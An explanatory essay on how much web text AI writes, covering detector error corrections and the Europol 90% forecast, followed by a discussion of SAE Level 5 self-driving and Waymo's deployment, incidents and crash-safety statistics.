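flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

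Suppose a detector flags 30% of pages and has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The true share is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. Out of 1,000 pages, AI wrote 250 and the detector catches 225 of them. It also wrongly flags 75 of the 750 human pages, for a total of 300 flagged pages.

Now suppose people edit their AI text before publishing it, and sensitivity falls to 60%. The same 30% flagged now implies a true share of 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. AI wrote 400 of the 1,000 pages, and the detector catches 240 of them and wrongly flags 60 of the other 600, which again makes 300. Nobody could tell the two situations apart without knowing the detector's sensitivity.

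Correcting for the error rates that Graphite measured changes the AI share only from 49.9% to 49.6%. But Graphite measured sensitivity on articles that three AI models wrote from a summary, with no human editing. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three commercial detectors missed at most 1% of AI passages written from a basic prompt, but 10–18% when the model was asked to imitate an author's style from five sample passages. If Graphite's detectors missed 18% of AI articles, the true share would be about 60%.

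Detectors can also miss text from newer models. In 2025, He and Govindan's method caught nearly all the sites they made with the AI website builder Wix. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the method missed all 67 sites they made with the new version. It also missed every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore present their 20.9% as a lower bound. Their figure for the first half of 2025 was 25.0%, and they suspect it fell because newer models' text is harder to detect, not because of a return to human writing.

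Specificity also varies with the kind of page. To measure it, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on pages archived before 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. Open Pangram, the free version of the detector, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages, but 28.5% of pages containing English and another language. Without correction, many of those bilingual pages would have been counted as AI-written before ChatGPT existed. Sensitivity was the bigger problem on pages with no English, where the detector caught only 36% of AI text in tests. The team therefore estimated separate error rates by language, page length and type of site, and allowed for uncertainty in those rates.

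These corrections explain only part of the gap between the two estimates for all pages. Visokay and colleagues put AI's share of English-only pages at 33% in August 2026. Bestvater and colleagues had put it at 10% a month earlier, using the same archive and the same detector, Open Pangram. If the detector had 99% specificity and 72.5% sensitivity, roughly what Visokay's team measured for fully AI-generated English text, correcting for its errors would raise Pew's 10% to only 13%.

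Much of the remaining difference probably comes from which pages the two studies counted and how strictly they set the detector. Visokay's team excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of the archive, while Pew scored the whole body text of each page. If none of the excluded pages would have been flagged, removing them would raise Pew's figure from 10% to 17% before any correction. Pew also seems to have used a stricter threshold, since it wrongly flagged fewer old pages, and a stricter threshold misses more AI text.

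The 24% figure is therefore the better estimate for pages with a reasonable amount of text. Its stated range of 22.9–24.4% is too narrow because it doesn't account for these choices. The true figure could well be higher, since the team had little labelled text from the newest models to measure sensitivity with.

Em dash counts, which don't rely on an AI detector, also support the upward trend. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found about twice as many em dashes per 10,000 words in 2026 as in early 2023. These counts can't show what percentage of the web is AI-written, because people can pick up the habit from AI.

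### The forecast of 90%

A widely repeated forecast held that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. It comes from *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by the EU's police agency, Europol. Europol wrote that "experts" estimated that "as much as 90%" of online content "may be synthetically generated" by that year, and cited one source in the footnote, Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*.

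People stated the forecast more confidently as it spread. Harrison reported it under the headline "Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026", which changed "may" to "will" and dropped "as much as". In May 2024 the Norwegian fact-checking organisation Faktisk rated the claim "not verifiable", according to a record in CIMPLE Explorer (2024), a database of fact-checks.

For text, no published measurement comes close to 90%. AI accounted for about 24% of all web pages in August 2026 and about half of new articles early that year. Even Ahrefs' figure, which includes pages with only a little AI text, is 74%.

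But Europol was discussing synthetic media, which it defined as media that AI has "generated or manipulated", so the forecast wasn't mainly about text. Schick's other predictions from the period concerned video. 80,000 Hours' *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* records her view that YouTubers would be able to produce Hollywood-quality content by the end of the decade. Nobody has measured the synthetic share of all images, video, sound and text together. Under Europol's definition, a holiday photo might count as synthetic if the phone's software had used AI to sharpen it, so the forecast could come true without anyone using AI to generate anything. The forecast failed for written web pages and was too vague to test for online content as a whole.

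### How much of it do people find and read?

Search results are the best available evidence on what people come across. Graphite's earlier research found that people had written 86% of the top Google results and 82% of the sources that chatbots cited, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*. Graphite suspects that AI's share of new articles stopped growing because publishers found that AI articles performed poorly in search and didn't bring in visitors.

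Comparing half of new articles with 14% of top results overstates the penalty on AI content, because search results also include pages from before ChatGPT. Ahrefs' *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (2026) disputes that Google marks pages down for using AI. On Bing, He and Govindan found hardly any penalty. They searched for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025 and classified 13.6% of the sites in the results as mostly AI-generated. The median rank of these sites was 12, compared with 11 for the others. For 44% of the questions, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly AI-generated site.

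AI text is less common on prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a measure of how many important sites link to them. In the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, AI had generated or edited text on 11.6% of pages. In the bottom tier, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, it had done so on 27.5%. The two lowest tiers accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021. The share was also lower on American government sites (5.8%) and university sites (6.1%) than on .com sites (29.5%).

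PageRank can also serve as a crude substitute for traffic, because it estimates how much time someone who followed links at random would spend on each site. Weighting each tier by that time instead of by its number of pages lowers AI's share from 24% to between 16% and 21%. But real people return to favourite sites instead of following links at random, and an obscure page may have no visitors for weeks.

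Well-established publications seem to use less AI text than the web as a whole, though the figures are older. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found signs of AI in about 9%, mostly in small local papers. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used detectors set to flag 1% of older articles, and these detectors flagged over 5% of new English ones.

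None of these studies measured reading. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) came closer, with an experiment on a news site in which one group of readers received AI-written answers to their searches and another didn't. The first group opened 1,953 words of articles and answers per reader, of which 126 words, or about 6%, were AI answers. These readers also opened 6.8% more article text than the others, so the answers didn't replace articles. The experiment recorded what text people opened and how long they spent on each page, but not whether they read every word.

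### Why cheap text can pass half

Graphite notes that paying a person to write an article can cost hundreds of dollars. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for an article, an AI model produces one for five cents, and each visit earns one cent from advertising. The freelancer's article needs 20,000 visits to cover its cost, while the AI's needs five. A publisher that doesn't care about quality can therefore profit from thousands of AI articles that each get very few readers.

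Some publishers seem to work this way. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and had together published more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single made-up author with an AI-generated portrait. At $200 an article, those posts would have cost $58 million. Another 32 near-identical sites carried no advertisements. They linked to sites that pay a Russian network to raise their search rankings, so their text could serve its purpose even if nobody read it.

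When articles cost little to produce, AI can write a large share of them and still account for very little of what people read. If people publish 1,000 articles a day with 1,000 readers each, and AI publishers add another 1,000 with five readers each, AI writes half of all articles but accounts for only 0.5% of reading. The quality of the human articles and what people read haven't changed. Counts of new games on Steam have the same weakness, because they don't measure how many people play each game.

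AI's share can even rise without any more AI text. If websites publish 100 AI-written articles and 150 human-written ones a day, AI's share is 40%. If some writers then lose their advertising income and the number of human-written articles falls to 90, AI's share rises to 53%. That would be a serious change for the writers, but it wouldn't require AI to improve.

Graphite's timeline suggests that the share of new articles written by AI depends only weakly on how capable the models are. The share rose fastest in the year after ChatGPT's release, when models were far less capable than today's. It then stayed near 50% from early 2025 to early 2026, while the models improved enormously. If it had risen from 49.9% to 51% last spring, we would have learned almost nothing new about what AI can do.

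A large increase in AI text doesn't necessarily make the web less accurate either. Dolezal and colleagues had people fact-check claims from their monthly samples and found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false claims, though with only 33 months of data, they could have missed a modest effect. They also found that AI-generated and AI-assisted sites were more similar to one another in meaning than human-written sites were, and considerably more positive in tone.

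### A stricter version

A more informative milestone would be people in a given country spending most of their voluntary reading time on text that AI wrote without human direction. To meet it, AI would have to decide what was worth writing about, find the material, and produce something people preferred to the alternatives. When a plumber asks a chatbot for a page about boiler repairs, the plumber has already decided what to write about.

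"Chosen" would exclude spam and documents that people have to read for work. Paying, subscribing or returning to the same publication would be good evidence of choice, but mostly AI-generated sites rarely seem designed to encourage any of these. He and Govindan found subscription or donation links on 3.1% of such sites, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and concluded that the mostly AI-generated sites tend to make money from one-off visits.

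Researchers could measure the milestone in four steps:

1. Recruit a representative panel of people who agree to have their reading recorded on their phones, computers and e-readers.
2. Sample passages in proportion to the time people spent on them, so that a novel someone read for ten hours counts far more than a page she closed after three seconds.
3. Run a detector on the passages, and correct the count using error rates measured on recent text of the same kinds.
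4. For a random selection of the AI passages, ask the publishers for prompts, drafts and editing records, because no detector can tell whether a person chose the subject.

The fourth step would be the hardest, since publishers with made-up authors are unlikely to cooperate. Researchers could count every refusal first as directed by a person and then as undirected, and report both results. If AI's share stayed above half in both, the missing records wouldn't change the finding of a majority.

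The rules would also have to cover chatbots, which about a quarter of American adults use daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. Someone who spends an hour a day reading a chatbot's answers and 20 minutes reading the news already reads mostly AI text. But that person's questions are a form of human direction, so it would be better to report chatbot answers separately, as the news experiment did. Otherwise people could meet the milestone by asking many questions, even if AI never found a subject of its own that anyone wanted to read about.

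## What is Level 5 self-driving, and does it require general intelligence?

A Level 5 car could drive itself wherever a typical person could. A Level 4 car doesn't need a human driver either, but it works only within limits its manufacturer sets, such as one city in reasonable weather. Level 5 probably doesn't require AGI, though this depends on how varied the surprises on the road are. AGI, however, should be able to drive, at least under definitions that include physical tasks. Companies may have little reason to build Level 5 cars, because Level 4 taxis could serve most paying passengers.

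### The SAE levels

The levels come from J3016, a document that SAE International first issued in 2014, adapting an earlier German scale that had no equivalent of Level 5. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, classifies a system by which parts of driving it performs and which it leaves to a person. These parts include steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the surroundings, but not deciding where and when to go.

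Someone or something also has to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. SAE calls this the fallback, which can mean driving on or bringing the car to a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Ordinary car, even with automatic emergency braking |
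| 1 | Shared | Person | Person | Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | The same, plus steering to stay in lane |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when alerted | Driving in motorway traffic jams |
| 4 | System | System | System | Driverless taxi within part of a city |
| 5 | System | System | System | Car that its owner sends to any airport to collect the family |

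At Level 2, the car may steer, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, she can look away but must be ready to take over within several seconds of an alert. At Level 4, she can sleep. If she doesn't wake up when the motorway ends, the car stops safely by itself.

Levels 1 to 4 work only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. These conditions can include the area, type of road, weather, time of day and speed. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Level 5 has no such limits. The 2026 edition of SAE's *Taxonomy* summarises it as "automated driving under all conditions in which humans can drive".

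A higher level doesn't necessarily mean more intelligent software. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, and SAE International points out that a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Judging a Level 4 car's abilities also requires knowing where and in what conditions it is designed to drive.

One drawback of using the scale as a milestone is that manufacturers assign the levels themselves, based on what they designed the system to do. SAE considers it impossible to specify tests that would conclusively verify a level. A car designed for Level 5 doesn't automatically lose the label if it fails on a particular road. People who want to bet on Level 5 therefore have to add their own test. They could randomly sample the journeys that ordinary drivers completed in a year, including winter journeys, and see how many the car can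 complete.

### One journey at Level 4 and Level 5

Suppose a woman on a farm wants a car to take her to a hospital in town. Snow has covered the lane markings on the farm road, but her neighbours are driving on it slowly. A Level 4 taxi that works only in town would refuse the booking. One that covers rural roads but not snow would also refuse, or would pull over if the snow started on the way. Both would be working as designed. A Level 5 car would have to drive as the neighbours do, slowing down, following the wheel tracks and leaving more room to brake.

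Further on, water covers one lane. A typical driver would judge the depth, watch whether other cars got through, and perhaps wait for a gap and go round on the other side. A Level 4 car can stop if its domain excludes standing water. A Level 5 car has to make the same judgement as the driver, although it may also stop. SAE lists flooded roads, white-out snowstorms and glare ice as conditions in which a Level 5 car might be unable to drive because human drivers couldn't either. The car may then pull over and wait for the conditions to clear. SAE doesn't say how deep the water has to be before a "typically skilled" driver would give up.

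When a police officer at a crash waves cars through a red light, a self-driving car has to recognise that she is an officer, that she is waving at it and not at the van behind, and that her signal overrides the light. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 3 system asks the person in the driver's seat to take over when emergency workers are diverting traffic. A Level 4 car could stop and call for help, but a Level 5 car has to follow the officer's signal and drive on.

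### Remote assistance

A car without a driver may still get help from people elsewhere. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists definitions for remote support among that year's main changes to the standard. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the car keeps doing all the driving.

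SAE International gives two examples of remote assistance. In one, a Level 4 car comes across unexpected roadworks, and a remote assistant gives it a new path around them. In the other, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to carry on.

Remote assistance is compatible with Levels 4 and 5, because the car can still reach a safe stop if nobody answers. Remote driving doesn't count as automation at any level, though a remote driver may retrieve a Level 4 car that has already stopped safely. If the system relies on a remote person to take over when it fails, it is only Level 3, even with nobody in the car. At Levels 1 and 2, a person outside the car is its driver, like someone who holds down a key fob button while the car parks itself.

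It is unclear whether a car that called for help with every empty bag would count as Level 5. It would still be doing all its own driving, but a typical driver wouldn't need to call anyone. The most sensible reading is that a Level 5 car may have assistants available but can't depend on them in situations a typical driver could manage. This matters if Level 5 is to be a test of intelligence, because recognising the bag takes the kind of common sense the test should measure, and in SAE's example a person supplies it.

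Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, says in *Advice, Not Control* (2026) that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, far too few to be driving them. The cars send requests for advice on situations such as unclear construction zones and irregular traffic control, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines* (2026). Waymo's chief safety officer told Congress that the driving system makes the final decision. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only an American team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car.

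It is less clear that cars reliably reject bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) investigated seven operators, and all of them claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous instructions. The office believes that a federal crash-safety investigation involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. If a car follows an instruction that its software should have rejected, whoever gave the instruction is close to driving the car.

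### What the car has to do

The first technical demand is perception. Cameras can capture signs and colours but work poorly in glare and darkness. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, captures shapes accurately but also picks up falling snow. Radar works well in fog and measures speed directly, but its picture is coarse. The car has to combine these signals and work out, several times a second, what is around it and what its sensors can't detect.

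The car then has to predict what other people will do. A pedestrian at the kerb might cross, wait or turn back, and her choice depends partly on whether the car slows down, so the car has to consider several possible futures and how its own behaviour would change them. It also has to plan a path that is safe and legal but not too cautious, because a car that waits for a perfectly clear gap may never join a busy motorway.

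Maps make all of this easier, so developers of Level 4 cars often survey an area in advance to record the position of every kerb, lane and traffic light. Level 5 cars can use such maps too, and one of SAE's examples is a car that can drive on all mapped roads in the United States that a person could navigate. But a detailed survey of every farm track would be expensive to keep up to date, and roadworks can make any map wrong overnight. A Level 5 car therefore has to drive safely even when its map is out of date or has little detail.

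Engineers can divide these jobs between separate programs or train one system to do them all. In a modular system, the perception program passes a list of objects to the prediction program, which passes likely movements to the planner. Engineers can test each program and see which one failed, but information gets lost between them. If the perception program outputs only "pedestrian, two metres from kerb", the planner cannot take into account that the pedestrian is looking at his phone.

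An end-to-end system is a neural network that learns to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and speed, usually by imitating human drivers. It can use details that engineers didn't think to specify. But its mistakes are harder to trace, and it has few examples to imitate in rare situations. Many designs mix the two approaches, for example by training the whole system together while keeping intermediate outputs that engineers can inspect, or by adding a separate safety check.

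Vision-language-action models use knowledge from outside driving. Developers start with a model trained on huge numbers of pictures and texts, then train it further to produce driving actions. The earlier training may enable the model to recognize that a loose mattress can fly off a roof rack, or to interpret a handwritten "bridge out" sign, even if no car in the fleet has ever encountered either. Some of these models can also describe their reasoning in words.

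These models, though, tend to be large and therefore slow, and a car at 60 miles per hour travels 27 metres in a second, so their reasoning can come too late. The explanation a model gives for an action may not be the real reason for it. General knowledge also helps only if the model notices what is in front of it, which the Claude models in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* often failed to do.

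### Is driving AI-complete?

A problem is AI-complete if only a system with general intelligence could solve it. Driving arguably qualifies because there is no limit to the strange situations a car can meet, so developers can't prepare for them all. People handle unfamiliar situations because they understand the world beyond the road. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours partly because she already knows that a child may follow a bouncing ball, that ice is slippery and that a man waving both arms probably wants her to stop.

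The opposing case is that driving needs only a few kinds of response. Whether the object in the road is a sofa, a fridge or a dead deer, the car can slow down and go round it. It can also have better sensors than a person, learn from more miles than anyone could drive in a lifetime, and stop when it is unsure.

Much depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. If there are 10,000 kinds, and each happens once in 100 million miles, a car would encounter one about every 10,000 miles. After 1 billion miles, a fleet would have encountered almost every kind, on average ten times each. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in February, driving that far would take just under five years.

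Now suppose there are 1 million kinds, and each happens once in 10 billion miles. A car still encounters one about every 10,000 miles, but after 1 billion miles the fleet has never encountered about 90% of the kinds. More driving would help only slowly, so the car would have to work out what to do from more general knowledge.

The number also depends on what the car needs to distinguish. If it only has to avoid large objects, the sofa and the fridge count as the same kind of event. If it has to tell an empty bag from a rock, or an officer's signal to go from her signal to stop, it needs finer categories and more understanding.

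A Level 4 car is allowed to stop whenever it reaches its limits, which is a strong argument that Level 4 doesn't require AGI. The argument is weaker for Level 5. A car that stopped on the snowy farm road while the neighbours drove past would fail the test, and stopping can be dangerous on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. Still, Level 5 requires only the ability of a typical driver, who also misreads signals and gets confused by roadworks.

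Level 5 could require common sense without requiring AGI. A driving system might understand ice, children and police officers very well but be unable to write a legal brief or learn accounting. Level 5 is therefore probably not AI-complete, although starting from a general model may be the best way to build it.

### Brooks's argument

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a human-level AGI ought to be able to drive a car at least as well as a person, but that a self-driving car doesn't need human-level intelligence. Driving is therefore a "lower bound" on AGI, meaning that AGI can't arrive before AI can drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, had said that driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far away, and probably much further.

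A reader replied that fully autonomous cars would need almost complete AGI unless people modified the roads. Brooks was "not so sure", though he admitted he might be too optimistic. He did expect changes to the roads to help cars drive themselves. Such changes would make the milestone easier to reach without making the cars more intelligent. For example, if every road had beacons to guide vehicles, a car could go almost anywhere with much less understanding.

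Brooks's logic is sound if AGI includes driving, but his dates are doubtful. Another reader quoted Urmson as expecting small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over the following decades. Brooks answered that the early cars wouldn't be Level 5. Even so, a forecast of how long driverless cars will take to spread includes the time to build factories, change laws and replace old cars. AGI could arrive before those changes are complete, because it would require the ability to drive rather than widespread use of driverless cars.

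Urmson also made his forecast while building self-driving cars as a separate technology. If general models improve faster than that technology, AGI could arrive first and then learn to drive. A self-driving forecast limits the date of AGI only if it accounts for this possibility.

Even under definitions that include physical tasks, an AGI might be unable to drive without suitable hardware and training. A model in a data centre, for example, might understand a junction perfectly but respond too slowly to steer through it. A fair test would give the system good sensors, fast enough computing and a chance to learn, just as people get driving lessons.

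Under those conditions, a system that still couldn't learn to drive would fail any definition of AGI that includes physical skills. But even superb driving wouldn't show that a system had general intelligence. The failure of today's cars doesn't show that AGI is absent either, because they don't necessarily run the most capable models.

### Why companies may stop at Level 4

A taxi company can choose which trips to offer. SAE International notes that the limits of a system's domain may reflect expected revenue and risk management as well as technology. Suppose a company can serve 97 million of the 100 million taxi trips that people in a region take each year, and earns $2 on each. Adding the other 3 million would earn it another $6 million a year. If the extra engineering and testing cost $500 million, recovering that would take more than 80 years. The remaining trips would probably also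 be the riskiest.

Remote assistance makes stopping at Level 4 cheaper still. In February, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and gave 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of staff time per ride, or about 90 cents at an assumed $30 an hour. Software that never needed advice would save at most that much, and the company would still want some staff to deal with crashes.

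If no company ever sells a Level 5 car, the reason could therefore be the market rather than a limit of AI. SAE also allows a car that can drive on every American road to count as Level 5 even if its manufacturer blocks it from entering Canada for legal or business reasons.

Private owners have more use for Level 5 than taxi companies do. A taxi passenger whose trip falls outside the domain can call a human driver, but a family that makes 1,000 trips a year needs its car for all of them. If the car can't handle 1% of those trips, the family is stuck ten times a year. For someone who can't drive, only Level 5 would give the same freedom that an ordinary car gives other people. But most families include someone with a licence, so a manufacturer could sell them a Level 4 car with a steering wheel and let that person drive the ten trips it can't handle.

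## How close are driverless cars to Level 5?

No car in service or on sale is at Level 5. Manufacturers assign the SAE levels themselves, so nobody certifies a car as Level 5. No company that runs a driverless service credibly claims to have reached it. Waymo's Level 4 taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel in 15 American metropolitan areas, and on city streets they are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But in November 2026 California banned them from its freeways, and later that month Waymo suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service because a storm was forecast.

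### Where nobody is at the wheel

Waymo has been adding cities quickly. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September, when Tampa, San Diego and Denver joined. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to anyone with the app on 14 October. Waymo doesn't publish fleet sizes by city, but Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a November recall covered all 4,488 of its vehicles.

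The best figures on rides come from California, where operators must report to a state regulator. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the weekly peak in April. From July to September, the cars drove 47.9% of their miles with no passenger on board.

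Tesla is far behind Waymo in driverless miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Tesla's Robotaxi service began with an employee in each car to monitor the driving. In August there were signs that the cars in Austin no longer carried one (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September Tesla announced that the service had passed one million miles without a monitor on board, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

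Tesla also plans to sell the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to private buyers, possibly before the end of 2026. Dow (2026) argues in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers wouldn't be able to use it. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software Tesla sells to ordinary owners, is Level 2 because the driver has to watch the road.

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go operates on a similar scale to Waymo. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. Waymo gave 4.08 million in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, but Baidu's figure is a year older and its service may have grown since. Some lorries also drive themselves. AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis* lists a new tool for hauliers that use driverless lorries from Aurora, Kodiak AI and PlusAI. It lets them log the automated parts of a trip without counting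 those hours against a driver.

| Service | Person responsible in the car | Reported scale | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | None | 15 US metropolitan areas, 4,488 vehicles (November 2026) | No freeway rides at present, little evidence on snow |
| Tesla Robotaxi | None for the miles counted here | 1 million miles (September 2026) | Austin and a few other US cities |
| Tesla's software for private cars | Driver, who must watch the road | Sold to ordinary owners | Level 2 |
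| Baidu Apollo Go | None | 3.1 million rides (third quarter of 2025) | Selected cities |

### Closed lanes, police signals and storms

In May 2026 Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin because its cars kept driving into roadworks. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In June the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix the software after at least 13 such incidents, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo resumed freeway rides at the end of July.

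The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every other market too. To get the ban lifted, it must prove that its cars can reliably detect roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

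Waymo issued two more recalls that month, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The company was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, but one report indicated that it had already updated the software for police signals, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

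Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after a recall meant to stop them. A typical driver routinely handles closed lanes and police signals, so the cars were failing at ordinary parts of driving, within the area and on the kinds of road Waymo had designed them for. A Level 5 car would need to handle these situations everywhere. Human drivers also drive into roadworks by mistake, and Waymo has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison with them.

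Bad weather is another weakness. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo said that its system could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was still working on snow. A year later, some of its cars stalled in heavy rain in San Francisco. When forecasters predicted more rain and king tides, which are unusually high and can flood low-lying streets, Waymo paused its service there from 23 November, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that the pause covered the whole Bay Area.

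Denver should provide better evidence on snow, since Waymo has just begun its first winter of public service there.

### How often the cars need help

Between July and September, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, an average of once every 206 miles. At that rate, a car that travelled 13,500 miles, roughly what the average American drives in a year, would need help about 66 times.

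Some of these stops may have been brief, and it is safer for a car to request help unnecessarily than to proceed when uncertain, so the figure doesn't show how often the car would have failed on its own. But few human drivers phone for advice more than once a week, and Waymo's rate was the same as in the previous quarter. If a Level 5 car can't depend on remote staff in situations a typical driver could manage, Waymo's cars are still a long way from Level 5.

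### Are they safer than people?

In their main peer-reviewed study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving across 11 types of crash. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The company counted every crash, whoever was at fault.

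The human baseline matters as much as the count of Waymo's crashes. The researchers built it in five steps:

1. They collected police crash records and estimates of total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates.
2. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo was using, which excluded freeways.
3. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.
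4. They raised the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of such crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police.
5. They counted vehicles in crashes and not the crashes themselves. When two human drivers collide, both are in the human population, but when a Waymo hits a human driver, only one vehicle is in Waymo's fleet.

Waymo has since applied this method to the 271.3 million miles its cars drove up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The table shows how the reduction varies by type of crash.

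| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The smallest reduction is for rear-end crashes, probably because a careful car can't do much about a driver behind who fails to brake.

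The allowance for unreported crashes is the most debatable step, because it relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The comparison for serious injuries includes no such allowance, and the reduction there is 95%, with about three crashes instead of the 58 that human drivers would have had.

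That result has held up over more miles. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* a 92% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths at 170 million miles, and Quartz (2026) reported a 94% reduction at about 220 million. Each total includes the earlier miles, so these are not independent tests, but if the early result had been luck, the reduction would probably have shrunk by now.

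Hawkins notes that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Quartz reports analysts' concerns that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The human baseline also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addressed this in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

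Empty cars could also account for some of the difference in injuries, since they have no occupants to hurt, but they can't explain most of it. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were down by 82% too.

Crash statistics also have a more serious gap: they miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its three cars entered the closed section of Route 101, so even a study that covered freeways would not have counted the incident. There is strong evidence that Waymo is safer than the average driver on the city streets it serves, but that evidence doesn't cover freeways or snow.

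Tesla's record is too short to judge. Human drivers would have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the streets where Waymo operates, so a fleet with the same crash rate would probably have none in a million miles.

### How many miles does it take to prove safety?

Deaths are so rare that proving a low death rate takes enormous mileage. If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *rn* is about 3. A fleet that has driven *n* miles without a death can therefore be 95% confident that its true rate is below

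3 / *n*.

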